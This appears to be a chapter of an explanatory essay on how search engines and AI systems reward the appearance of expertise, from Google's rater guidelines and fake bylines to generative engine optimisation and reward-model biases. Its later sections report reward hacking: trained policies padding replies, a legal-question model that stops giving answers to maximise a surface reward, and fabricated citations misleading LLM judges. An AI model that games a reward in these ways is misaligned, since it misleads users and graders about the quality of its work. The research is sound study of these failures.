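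The tests also resemble the text that the filters prefer. Nait Saada and colleagues found that commonly used classifiers select text close to the benchmarks, and that using ARC-Easy questions as the good examples raised a model's ARC-Easy score the most. Oard made a similar complaint about Google's lead over Bing, which was measured by the score Google trained on. A filter built to find school-level explanations should raise scores on school-level questions. Its effect on specialist knowledge needs separate tests, particularly when its grading scale gives advanced material lower scores.

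Turki and colleagues found that a classifier trained only on Nordic languages chose French text that produced a better model than text chosen by a classifier trained on French. They write that they cannot tell whether the classifier had learned something general about good explanations or had picked up on formatting that the good examples shared in every language, since many came from Wikipedia or from sets of questions and answers.

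They did try to make the classifier's task harder. They contrasted good examples with pages that an earlier classifier had rated somewhat above average, which were typically fluent but of little use, rather than with random web pages. This improved the results for French and Spanish. It is a sensible way to catch the successors of content farms, whose pages are designed to be fluent.

Catching fluent falsehoods the same way would require many pages correctly labelled as false. People can produce such labels, but only slowly. Zhang and colleagues' three annotators agreed on which documents contained defects at 0.92, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Six language models given the same instructions agreed with the human labels at between 0.16 and 0.57.

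## Author credentials and site reputation in search results and AI answers

A classifier given only the wording of a medical article can't determine whether the article is right. Most readers can't either, so they look at who wrote it and who published it. A cardiologist's name adds information because the title takes years to earn, and a hospital's name does because publishing bad advice could damage its reputation. Since 2014, Google has told its quality raters to consider authors' credentials and publishers' reputations. Publishers responded by displaying credentials more prominently, and some invented credentials or exploited another site's reputation.

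### The four parts of E-E-A-T

Google's *General Guidelines* (2025) explain the four parts to raters roughly as follows:

- Experience: the writer has first-hand or life experience of the topic, as when a product reviewer has used the product.
- Expertise: the writer has the necessary knowledge or skill. An electrician has it for advice on rewiring a house, and an enthusiast for antique homes does not.
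- Authoritativeness: people know the writer or site as a go-to source, like the government page for renewing a passport.
- Trust: the page is accurate, honest, safe and reliable.

Trust is the central part of E-E-A-T, and the other three (experience, expertise and authoritativeness) serve as evidence for it. Google gives the example of a financial scam whose author is highly experienced, skilled and known as the person to go to for running scams. The page still has low E-E-A-T because it is untrustworthy. High scores on the other three therefore can't make up for low trust, as they could in a weighted sum.

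Google (2022) added experience to the list only in December 2022, to recognise people who know a subject from their own lives. Someone filling in a tax return needs an accountant's advice, but someone choosing tax software may learn more from people who have used it.

Google sets a stricter standard for pages on "Your Money or Your Life" topics, where bad information could damage people's health, finances or safety, or harm society. Tsunami evacuation routes clearly qualify, a weather forecast may, and a list of music award winners does not. In doubtful cases, raters ask whether a careful person would look for an expert and whether even a small mistake could do harm. Informational pages on topics that clearly qualify must be accurate. Medical advice should agree with established expert consensus, and raters should judge a site's reputation by what experts in the field think of it.

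Few raters are experts in the field. Google tells them to spend a few minutes examining a page's main content, and to look for further evidence in what the site says about itself, in independent sources and in anything else on the page, such as readers' comments. Because Google expects some gaming, it tells raters to believe reputable outsiders over the site when the two disagree, and to remember that anyone, including the owner, can write a customer review. It also tells them not to penalize a small site because nobody has written about it.

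By Spence's reasoning, independent coverage of a publisher should stay informative for longer than the publisher's "About us" page, because the publisher can rewrite that page in an afternoon but needs someone else's cooperation to get coverage.

### Rater instructions, ranking signals and publishers' beliefs

Google publishes its instructions to raters, but they do not describe how it ranks pages. Google does not give pages an E-A-T score, according to the SEO specialist Jennifer Slegg, whose talk on the guidelines Search Engine Land covered. It uses signals that raters do not calculate, such as PageRank, as proxies for what they look for.

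Many publishers believe that following Google's quality rater guidelines will raise their rankings. FatRank's *EEAT Quality Rater Guidelines*, an SEO company's blog post, concedes that ratings don't directly affect rankings, then tells readers that the guidelines show exactly what Google wants to rank and that "simple math" will get a site to first place. Consultants sell "EEAT optimization" on the same belief. Practical Ecommerce's *Google's EEAT Done Right* warns against such services and points out that Google has never suggested improving E-E-A-T as a way to recover lost rankings.

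The publishers are partly right that author biographies may help a page rank, but wrong about how, since no known formula adds points for them. Ben Gomes, then Google's head of search, told CNBC in 2018 that Google's guidelines for search raters show where it wants its algorithm to go. The 2025 edition says that ratings also supply examples of helpful and unhelpful results, which are used to improve search engines. Ranking models learn partly from raters' grades, so they could come to favour pages with biographies if raters do.

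There isn't much outside evidence that this has happened. Cyrus Shepard, who runs the SEO site Zyppy, compared sites that gained and lost in Google's 2023 updates and reported that author boxes did not explain the difference. This kind of comparison can miss a small effect, but it doesn't support the claims of people who sell author boxes.

### Biographies, review labels and invented authors

In a public explanation of its guidelines, Google described a medical institution's health site with content from doctors as having high E-A-T. A site without doctors can imitate the visible parts of that description. Many health sites now add a biography, a "medically reviewed by" line and a list of references to each article. Practical Ecommerce similarly recommends that businesses list their founders' education and awards, important customers, citations, testimonials and full contact details, and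 use structured data (labels in the page's code) so that machines can find them all.

None of this is dishonest if the details are true, and readers benefit from knowing who runs a site. But the page looks the same however much work went into it. If a doctor charges $200 an hour, a careful 45-minute review of an article costs the publisher $150 and a five-minute skim costs about $17, yet the publisher can print the same reviewer credit after either. A publisher willing to lie can print it without paying anyone, so the credit can lose its value as quickly as a forged byline does.

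Some publishers did lie, or bought from suppliers who did. In November 2023 the news site Futurism reported that *Sports Illustrated* had published product reviews under the names of people who did not exist. One of them, Drew Ortiz, had a biography about a life spent outdoors and a portrait that was for sale on a website of AI-generated faces. After Futurism asked about the authors, their pages disappeared. The magazine's publisher said that a contractor, AdVon Commerce, had supplied the articles and had assured the publisher that people wrote them under pen names. The publisher ended the partnership. Whether people or software wrote the reviews remained in dispute, but the biographies were false in either case.

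Later fakes appeared in news outlets as well as on a site's own pages. In 2025 the trade publication *Press Gazette* investigated Barbara Santini, a supposed Oxford-educated psychologist whom many British news outlets had quoted, and could not establish that she existed. Her comments had promoted an online sex-toy shop. The same year *Press Gazette* reported that *Wired*, *Business Insider* and other outlets had removed articles by a freelance journalist called Margaux Blanchard, who also appeared to be invented.

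These cases are harder for raters to catch than a false biography on a publisher's own site. A rater who doubts a psychologist's credentials should search for independent references, and in Santini's case that search would have turned up articles in well-known newspapers. Journalists often find experts by posting requests online, and companies answer them because a quotation usually comes with a mention or a link. A language model can write a plausible comment on any subject within seconds, so answering every request now takes very little effort. The newspapers' reputation then makes the invented expert look credible, much as links from respectable sites to Gyöngyi's honey pots helped the spammers who built them.

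In January 2025, Google added a warning about invented authors to the chapter of its rater guidelines on pages that deserve the lowest rating. In the passage that Practical Ecommerce reproduces, Google asks raters to watch for AI-generated content with made-up author profiles, including AI-generated portraits, and for false claims to credentials, such as a writer who pretends to be a medical professional. This should help raters catch portraits like Ortiz's, which an image search can expose, but a rater with a few minutes is unlikely to detect a fake author who has press coverage.

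### Rented and inherited reputation

A publisher without a reputation can also put its pages on a reputable site. Google's quality score depends mostly on the site, so a new page on a newspaper's domain starts with an advantage over the same page on a new domain. The SEO industry calls this parasite SEO. Typical examples are coupon pages on news sites and credit card or mattress rankings that an outside company produces under a magazine's name.

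Suppose a coupon company would earn $2,000 a month from pages on its own new domain and $50,000 a month from the same pages on a newspaper's site. It would profit from the move as long as it paid the newspaper less than $48,000 a month, whether or not the coupons worked. As with paid links, the space goes to whoever earns the most per visitor. *Sports Illustrated* had also lent its name this way by publishing an outside supplier's articles under the names of invented reviewers.

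A site's reputation can also remain after the people who earned it have left. When a site closes and its owner stops paying for the domain name, other sites' links to it remain. Someone who buys the name acquires those links and whatever standing the search engine gives them. *Wired* reported in early 2024 that a Serbian entrepreneur had bought the domain of The Hairpin, a women's culture site that closed in 2018, and filled it with AI-generated articles, as he had done with many other abandoned domains. The original links were honest judgements by people who liked the site, and those people had no reason to go back and remove them.

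Google named both practices as spam in March 2024. It acted against the reuse of expired domains immediately and gave sites that hosted other companies' pages about two months to stop. A search engine can in principle detect a new owner fairly easily, because the content and the domain's registration tend to change at the same time. Hosted pages are harder to judge, because the site's owner hasn't changed and may approve of everything the other company publishes.

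### Google's site reputation policy and the European Commission

Hosts began to argue that they were involved in the content through licensing agreements, part-ownership or editorial supervision. Google rejected this argument in *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (November 2024), saying that no amount of involvement by the host changes the fact that the content is third-party or makes it fair to exploit the host's ranking signals. Freelance articles and properly labelled affiliate links are still acceptable. Content violates the policy only if it comes from a third party and is an attempt to profit from signals that the host earned mainly with its own work.

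Google's advice on moving pages shows most clearly that it objects to where a page gets its reputation, regardless of whether the page is accurate. A publisher that moves offending content to another folder or subdomain of the same site hasn't solved the problem and risks a wider penalty. Moving it to a new domain with no reputation is usually fine, even if the content is unchanged, as long as the old address doesn't redirect there and any links from the old site carry the "nofollow" label.

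Google enforces the policy mainly through manual actions, which are penalties that a human reviewer applies to a specific site. In late 2024, SEO analysts saw prominent sections fall steeply in Google's results, including Forbes Advisor, which ​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​offers product advice under the Forbes name.

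Publishers objected that sponsored sections, affiliate reviews and commercial partnerships are ordinary ways for a news organisation to earn money, and that a manual action could remove one from search almost overnight. They also have a reasonable point that when a newspaper selects and checks an outside company's reviews, its reputation is some evidence of their quality, because bad reviews would damage its name. Google's rule treats careful hosts and negligent ones alike. Google can reply that it has no reliable way to tell them apart, and that every host will claim to be careful.

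In November 2025 the European Commission opened an inquiry into whether Google's site reputation abuse policy demoted publishers for a legitimate business practice. The inquiry falls under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, which allows fines of up to 10 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google May Adjust Its Site Reputation Abuse Policy For EU News Sites* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Google had offered to change how it applied the policy to news sites.

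Under Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), announced on August 28, the policy's manual actions have not affected search results for users in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein) since August 30. For those users, Google may instead separate the affected section from the rest of the site, so that over time it ranks on its own merits. Manual actions still apply outside the area. Some site owners can now take a dispute to mediation if Google rejects their appeal.

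*Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google made the change to settle the inquiry and avoid a fine. Google has not conceded the argument, and still warns that too broad a reading of the law could keep it from dealing with real threats to its results. *Google-Mails* (Dobler, 2026) reports that in November Google was emailing the owners of sites it had penalised earlier to tell them that the penalties no longer counted in the area. The announcements describe a settlement offer that Google has put into practice, and none mentions a formal decision by the Commission to close the case.

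Ranking a section separately from its host site may work better than penalising it, because a penalty requires a reviewer to decide what the publisher intended. If the section has to rank on its own links and content, the coupon company in the example gains nothing from the newspaper's name and has no reason to pay for it. But Google has to recognise which sections to separate, and a careful host's reviews also lose the benefit of the host's reputation.

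### What gets a page into an AI answer

Search engines and chatbots now answer many questions by retrieving a handful of web pages and having a language model write an answer from them, with links to the sources. Google shows these answers, which it calls AI Overviews, above its ordinary results, and it also offers a chatbot-style search called AI Mode. To influence an answer, a publisher needs the system to retrieve its page and the model to use it. Marketers call this work generative engine optimisation, or GEO.

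The name "generative engine optimization" comes from an experiment by Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues, reported in *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization* (2024). For each query in a large set, they took the top five Google results and had GPT-3.5 write an answer that cited them. They then had a model rewrite one of the five pages in a particular way and generated the answer again. Their main measure was the page's share of the answer, based on the number of words in sentences that cited it, with earlier sentences given more weight. With five sources, the average share is about 20 percent.

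| Change to the page | Average share of the answer |
|---|---|
| None | 19.3% |
| More of the query's keywords | 17.7% |
| Added citations to sources | 24.6% |
| Added statistics | 25.2% |
| Added quotations | 27.2% |

Keyword stuffing, which fooled search engines in the 1990s, slightly reduced a page's visibility. The changes that worked imitated the habits of a careful writer. Adding quotations increased a page's visibility by about 41 percent, even though the page's author had learned nothing new about the subject. The researchers did not test whether the additions made the pages more accurate.

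Pages' shares of an answer add up to a fixed total, so they can't all gain. When Aggarwal and colleagues added citations to all five pages, the page that Google had ranked fifth more than doubled its share on average, and the first-ranked page lost about 30 percent of its share. This may help small sites with something to contribute, but Google's ranking contains information about reputation, built up from links and years of user behaviour, and in this test a cosmetic change overrode some of that information.

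In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) showed models real web pages arguing opposite sides of contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and recorded which side the answer took. The answers more often agreed with pages that were more obviously relevant to the question. Scientific references and a neutral tone, which people tend to find important, made little difference.

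Citations helped in one experiment and hardly mattered in the other, but the two measured different outcomes. Aggarwal and colleagues measured how much of an answer drew on a page, and a page full of figures and quotations gives a model plenty to reuse. Wan and colleagues measured which claim the model's answer adopted. A page can supply half the sentences in an answer even if the answer doesn't adopt the page's main point. Both studies used models from around 2023, and current systems may weigh sources differently.

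Neither result is good evidence that expertise is rewarded. A publisher can easily add statistics to a page, and can make the page relevant to a question by doing little more than repeating the question and answering it.

### Propaganda and questions with few sources

Relevance matters most when few pages address a question. This is central to a dispute over the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages and have few human readers.

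NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network about a third of the time. It tested 15 such claims and concluded that the network had gotten its claims into Western AI tools by publishing huge numbers of articles online. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* In their test of four chatbots, 5 percent of responses repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to the network's sites, mostly on questions that reputable outlets had not covered, a gap researchers call a data void. In many of those cases the chatbot also warned that the source was doubtful.

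Much of the difference between a third and 5 percent probably comes from the questions. NewsGuard built its test around claims it already knew the network had spread, and some of its prompts imitated a person trying to produce propaganda. That is a fair test of whether a system can fail, but it overstates how often ordinary users would see such failures. NewsGuard also sells data about false claims to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in the problem being serious.

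The two accounts of the cause are closer than they sound. A data void explains why a chatbot cites a propaganda site on one question and ignores it on another. But the propagandists may still have had influence, because someone had to fill the void, and a publisher with thousands of articles a day can fill many, as Demand Media did. The better supported conclusion is that flooding the web has had little effect on well-covered subjects but can have a large effect where there is no competition. Reputable publishers can also fill such a gap by writing about the subject.

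### Companies that rank themselves first

Until recently, very few pages also answered questions like "what is the best help desk software?" Lily Ray, an SEO consultant, thinks most companies were too embarrassed to publish a list ranking themselves first in their industry. That embarrassment faded once AI answers began to draw on such lists. In *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, Ray found 184 of these pages from 146 software brands in her data, with a sharp increase in 2025. Some companies had published hundreds or thousands of them.

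Companies had good reason to publish lists that ranked their own products. *Has Google demoted listicles?* (Indig, 2026) cites research in which lists made up 43.8 percent of 26,283 pages that ChatGPT used as sources, more than any other type of page. In January 2026 Google appeared to demote self-ranking lists, and several software companies that relied on them lost between 29 and 49 percent of their visibility in its results within weeks. Google did not announce such a change, and most of the sites Ray examined had also mass-produced AI content, so the lists may not have been the only or main cause.

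Ray then tested whether the lists still worked in AI answers. She took 100 queries of the form "best [category] software" and used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to collect Google's AI Overviews for them in April, May and June 2026. About 80 queries produced an Overview. Ray counted a brand as cited if its own list appeared among the sources, and as recommended if the answer named it as a choice. The answers cited 323 self-ranking lists, and 224 of these (69 percent) belonged to brands that the same answer did not recommend.

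*Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by October the share had reached 83 percent and Google's AI Overviews were citing 38 percent fewer self-ranking listicles. Ray has a commercial stake in findings that make risky tactics look dangerous. She founded one search consultancy, is a vice-president at another company that sells SEO services, and has spent much of 2026 working with businesses that Google has penalised.

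Ray argues that Google now decides separately whether to cite a page and whether to believe its author. For "best help desk software", the AI Overview cited lists by two vendors, Pylon and Crisp, but recommended neither company. It recommended Zendesk, Freshdesk and Help Scout, which both lists had included as competitors. She argues that a small company's list therefore counts in favor of its rivals.

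This would be a sensible way to read a self-ranking list. Any vendor can put itself first, so the top entry shows only who published the page. Because praising a competitor could lose it a sale, a vendor has little reason to do so unless leaving the competitor out would look absurd. Google asks its raters to discount self-praise in the same way, since its guidelines describe a manufacturer's review of its own product as a conflict of interest.

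The figures support a weaker claim than Ray's. If each answer recommended five products and 30 vendors had equal chances, each vendor would be missing from 83 percent of answers whether or not it had published a list. To show that the lists backfire, Ray would have to compare these brands with similar ones whose lists the answers did not cite. The rise from 69 to 83 percent is more informative, if she counted the same way both times, because the number of vendors can't have changed much in a few months.

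Scrunch, which sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers, compared answers that cited a brand's own list with answers that did not. Rijo (2026), in *Self-ranked brands gain AI recommendations from 4% to 7%, Scrunch finds*, reports that answers mentioned the brand 39 percent of the time when they cited its list and 19 percent when they did not, while recommendations rose only from 4 to 7 percent. Most self-ranked brands still went without a recommendation, as in Ray's data, but a cited list was associated with a better chance of getting one. This may be because an AI system is more likely to find and cite a list by a company that was already prominent.

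Ordinary search results also provide mixed evidence of a crackdown. Indig analysed 5.32 million rows of search results and found lists on 55.1 percent of top-ten results pages. *Vendor listicles gain 38% median traffic since Google's January demotion* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the median vendor's list had gained 38 percent in traffic since the January demotion. If Google did act in January, it seems to have penalised the heaviest users of the tactic and left the typical list alone.

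In Ray's data, the recommended brands seem to differ from the others mainly in reputation. In most of the categories she checked, they had many more sites linking to them and more mentions in AI answers, while the excluded brands often had good pages. She warns that nobody outside Google can be sure of the reason. If she is right, AI answers have moved from a signal that anyone can easily produce to one that depends on other people's approval, which puts newcomers at the same disadvantage as links did. A large company can still rank itself first and get the recommendation.

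Companies that can't profit from praising themselves can pay others to do it, and some already pay for places in other sites' "best of" articles so that chatbots will recommend them. In May 2026, Google (2026) published a guide to appearing in AI answers, which recommended unique content and tried to correct popular myths about generative engine optimization (GEO). Headlines collected by Search Engine Roundtable (2026) for that month report that Google strongly warned against manipulating mentions and that its spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode.

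### Google's October 2026 guidance

On October 1 and 2, 2026, Google rewrote parts of its advice on AI-written pages and fake authors. Google now says it is "critical" to fact-check and review all AI-generated content. This includes text that readers rarely notice, such as page descriptions, structured data and alternative text for images, because all of it can appear in search results.

Ray treats the new wording as her strongest evidence that Google will soon act against such pages on a large scale. She says that mass-produced AI content is the most common factor behind the penalties she has examined this year, and that Google's AI answers can repeat errors from that content as facts. Rijo notes that Ray made a similar forecast in December 2025, three months before a spam update in March, and that she claims no inside knowledge. The November core update began five weeks after her essay,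 but Google updates its systems so often that a forecast without a date or a precise target is hard to get wrong.

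## How reward models score the appearance of expertise

A reward model's only input is the prompt and the reply, so any signs of expertise must come from the text. A chatbot's reply has no byline, and no publisher risks its reputation by printing it. Experts' answers often run long, use technical terms, cite sources and sound confident. A language model can easily produce all of these features whether or not its answer is right, so by Spence's reasoning they should lose their value as signs of expertise soon after developers begin to reward them.

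### Pairs of answers that differ in one feature

It is hard to tell from ordinary replies which features a reward model responds to, because the features occur together. Longer replies, for instance, usually contain more facts. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) separated the features by building counterfactual pairs, two versions of one answer that differ mainly in one feature. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate a feature, then rewrite that version to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other because a comparison with the original would also have included any other changes caused by rewriting.

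In one pair, the plain version says that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight, while the jargon version uses the terms "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". Besides jargon, the features were length, list formatting, sycophancy and vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones. Thumbs-up data also encouraged sycophancy in GPT-4o.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used 100 questions per feature and took the majority view of three people on each pair. For each reward model, they calculated skew, the share of pairs in which the model scores the exaggerated version higher, and miscalibration, the share in which the model and the human majority disagree. Both are needed because a model and a group of people could each pick the exaggerated version half the time and still disagree about every pair.

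The four reward models tested were all trained on the same public collection of comparisons. They scored the jargon version higher in 47.5 percent of pairs, while people preferred it in 20.9 percent. For length, the figures were 60.1 and 33.7 percent. Miscalibration, the rate at which the models disagreed with the human majority, averaged 39.4 percent across the five features and exceeded 50 percent for jargon and vagueness. Random choice would disagree half the time, so the models did no better than chance on those two features.

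Reward models favoured the five exaggerated features, while people mildly disliked them. The amount of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The exception was list formatting, which people liked about as much as the models did.

These figures measure how far reward models diverge from human preferences, not how far they diverge from the truth. Most of the judges were crowd workers, who may have rejected jargon because they found it hard to read, and a specialist might have chosen differently. The researchers themselves judged the answers for vagueness, which were about language technology research, and they knew what they were testing. Still, a reward model that favours vague answers to technical questions is hard to defend on any view of expertise. In one example, people chose an answer with specific technical details, but the model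 gave a higher score to one that listed eight broad aspects of the topic without explaining any of them.

### How a slight tilt becomes a strong preference

The reward models favoured jargon more than people did, even though they learned from human choices. To find the cause, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the training data. When only one of the two replies contained jargon, annotators had chosen the reply with jargon 54.4 percent of the time. For list formatting, the figure was 65.5 percent. Replies with technical terms may also have been better informed, which would have given annotators good reason to choose them.

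Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that learned this tilt and nothing else would give jargon a bonus of

log(0.544 / 0.456) ≈ 0.176 points

The reward model gives jargon a tiny bonus, so when two replies are otherwise equal, the one with jargon always scores higher, even though annotators chose it only slightly more often than not.

Training a policy on the scores can magnify the tilt further. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the policy that maximises the objective is

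new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

Suppose 10 percent of the starting model's replies use jargon, and replies with and without it are otherwise equally good. The share of replies that use jargon at the end of training then depends on β, which sets how heavily training penalizes drift from the starting model.

| β | Share of replies with jargon after training |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 39% |
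| 0.05 | 79% |
| 0.02 | 99.9% |

Training usually stops well short of this limit, and jargon is only one of many things that affect the reward model's score. Still, a β of 0.02 is realistic, and two experiments described below used it. GRPO, a popular training method, can also amplify small differences in score. It samples a group of replies to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score, and divides the result by the spread of the scores. If the replies in a group differ only in jargon, a bonus of 0.176 points has the same effect as a bonus of 17.6.

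### Retraining the reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with more counterfactual examples. They took comparisons in which neither reply showed a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected reply, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the original winner. Training on 500 to 1,000 such examples per feature reduced average miscalibration from 39.4 to 32.5 percent.

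Most of the gain came from vagueness, where miscalibration fell by about 23 percentage points, and jargon, where it fell by about 17. Miscalibration on length fell by 3.4 points, too little to distinguish from no change with 100 pairs. On list formatting and sycophancy, miscalibration rose by about 4 or 5 points, also within the margin of error. When the researchers trained on length, jargon and vagueness together, the models moved closer to people on length and jargon, and the models' preference for vague answers weakened.

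| Feature | Exaggerated version scored higher, before | After joint retraining | People's preference for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 45.2% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | about 23% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | 38.5% | – |

The retrained models did almost as well as before on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. But every new example added the feature to a reply that annotators had already rejected, so the models were trained to score jargon lower whatever the question. This could penalise a cardiologist's answer to another cardiologist. The researchers also did not train a policy against the corrected models, so they did not test whether the correction still works when a policy is optimised for high scores.

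### Length and what replaced it

Length is the best documented of these biases. Wang and colleagues recount experiments by Singhal and colleagues in which policies padded their replies with repetition and empty phrases, making them steadily longer during training. Length alone accounted for a large part of the apparent improvement. Reward models that grade reasoning step by step showed a similar bias, giving longer steps higher scores even when the logic was the same.

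Search engines faced this problem early because longer pages tend to contain more of a query's words. The BM25 formula therefore adjusts for page length. Early reward models had no such adjustment, and developers added one only after replies had become long-winded.

Length bias now varies between reward models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) still describes reward models as often giving long replies high scores regardless of how helpful they are. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested several recent models trained to have no length bias and found signs that they score long replies slightly too low. Results from 2023 or 2024 are therefore a poor guide to how any particular reward model treats length today.

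Removing the bias may also bring out another one. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with GRPO against a modern reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

adjusted reward = reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

The experiment used penalty weights (λ) of 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each. The penalty shortened the replies as intended. It also made the model overconfident and less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, but didn't change its scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed during training, so the penalty must have caused both effects.

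Lamparth and colleagues explain this as optimisation pressure moving from one feature to a correlated one. Publishers similarly moved from repeating keywords to buying links once search engines relied less on keywords. But part of the effect may have a simpler explanation, since a very short answer has no room for qualifications. These penalties were also severe, and gentler ones might do less damage. At λ = 4, an extra 100 tokens lowered the score by four points, and under the Bradley–Terry formula an answer with a four-point lead has a 98 percent chance of being preferred.

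Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of replies can show whether a correction has removed a bias or moved it elsewhere. Researchers can find out by measuring several features of the trained policy's own replies. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections and found none that reported the evidence needed to tell.

### A model rewarded for sounding like a lawyer

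Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, tested what happens when a reward contains nothing except signs of expertise. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question, such as whether a piece of evidence counts as hearsay. The prompt told it to read the scenario, answer the question and finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". The reward ignored that answer:

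reward = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal terms + 0.3 × words

The formula measures each quantity in standard deviations from the starting model's average, capped at three in either direction. About 67 extra words add 0.3 points, and the reward for length keeps rising until a reply reaches about 308 words. A bare "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1 even if it is correct.

The reward rose steadily through training, and on 320 new questions the trained model showed more of every feature it had been paid for.

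| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per reply | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per reply | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per reply | 107 | 193 |
| Replies with a properly formatted answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Accuracy on all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Accuracy when it answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |

Accuracy on all questions counts a missing answer as wrong, and the missing answers explain the whole collapse. After training, the model answered only about 35 of the 320 questions and got 65.7 percent of those right, so its accuracy on all questions was about 7.2 percent (0.109 × 0.657 ≈ 0.072). The model may not have become worse at law, but with so few answers the 65.7 percent could easily be luck. On a separate set of 84 questions, it answered five and got one right.

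Sahoo and Shenk call this the Saul Goodman effect, after the television lawyer, and prove that leaving out the answer is an optimal response to a reward that depends only on surface features and doesn't penalize a missing answer. They reason that if a model can write equally long and citation-filled text with or without an answer, including the answer adds no reward, and any reply that gives a brief answer receives less.

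Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge a more mundane explanation, that many replies may have been cut off before they reached the answer. The experiment limited replies to 256 tokens, and the answer was supposed to come last. Replies averaged 136 tokens near the start of training and 250 in its second half. Since nearly every reply reached the limit, the cut-off could account for most of the missing answers. Running the trained model again with a higher limit would settle the matter, but Sahoo and Shenk have not done so. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the model learned to avoid committing itself, and better evidence that the reward for length left too little room for the answer.

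Sahoo and Shenk also wrote the reward by hand and ran the training only once. Their formula failed much as a search engine would if it ranked recipes by counting the word "omelet". A reward model learned from human comparisons would probably have done better, because people would often reject a reply that never reached a conclusion. A rubric reward is closer to their formula when it gives points for features such as citing a relevant case.

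In the set of 84 questions, a program extracted 12 case names from the trained model's replies, and all 12 passed a check of their form. *Boxx v. Long* appeared five times. *Bowers v. Hardy* looks like a garbled version of *Bowers v. Hardwick*, a real Supreme Court case. Some real names looked false because the program had shortened them, such as *States v. Scott* for *United States v. Scott*. Sahoo and Shenk therefore don't say how many cases the model invented. To find out, someone would have to look up each case in a legal database, while the model can write another citation in a few tokens.

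### References that readers do not open

Most people who see a reference in a chatbot's answer do not look it up. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) used the same blind comparisons as Chatbot Arena to collect about 12,000 votes on answers from AI models that can search the web. They added features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry formula, as Chatbot Arena had done with writing style, to estimate how strongly each was associated with winning. Users favoured longer answers (a coefficient of 0.33) and answers with more citations (0.21).

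For about 800 conversations, a language model also checked whether each cited page supported its claim. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported their claims and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. At either value, an answer one unit ahead on the study's normalised scale would win about 57 percent of votes against an otherwise equal rival. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect.

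These are correlations, and Miroyan and colleagues did not add or remove citations to see whether votes changed. An answer with many irrelevant citations might have been better in other ways. But 0.29 and 0.27 are nearly equal, as one would expect if most voters never opened the links, and a reward model trained on such votes would learn to give credit for both kinds of citation.

Rewarding answers for their references repeats the history of on-page credentials, such as the "medically reviewed by" line, more closely than the history of links from other sites, because the writer of an answer chooses its references.

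### Fake references in front of LLM judges

An LLM judge might do better than a hurried voter, because it was trained on a great deal of text and may be able to detect that a source does not exist. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) tested this with invented sources. A language model filled in a template with a random surname, a random year, a page number and a title containing keywords from the sentence the source was meant to support.

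Yin, Wu and colleagues at the bank Capital One ran the most useful recent test, reported in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026). They took questions that tempt people into common misconceptions and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. In one version they added fabricated studies and institutions to the incorrect answer. In another they made the incorrect answer sound certain and the correct one hesitant. The table gives the share of 500 pairs in which each judge chose the correct answer.

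| Judge | Fake citations | Fake citations, with a warning | Confident tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 99.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 92.8% |

Yin and colleagues did not report how the judges did on unaltered answers. The confident-tone results give a rough baseline because both tests drew on the same collection of questions, and a cautious one because that test also weakened the correct answers. Against that baseline, fake citations misled Claude Opus 4.6 on about a fifth of the pairs and reduced Gemma's accuracy to the level of guessing.

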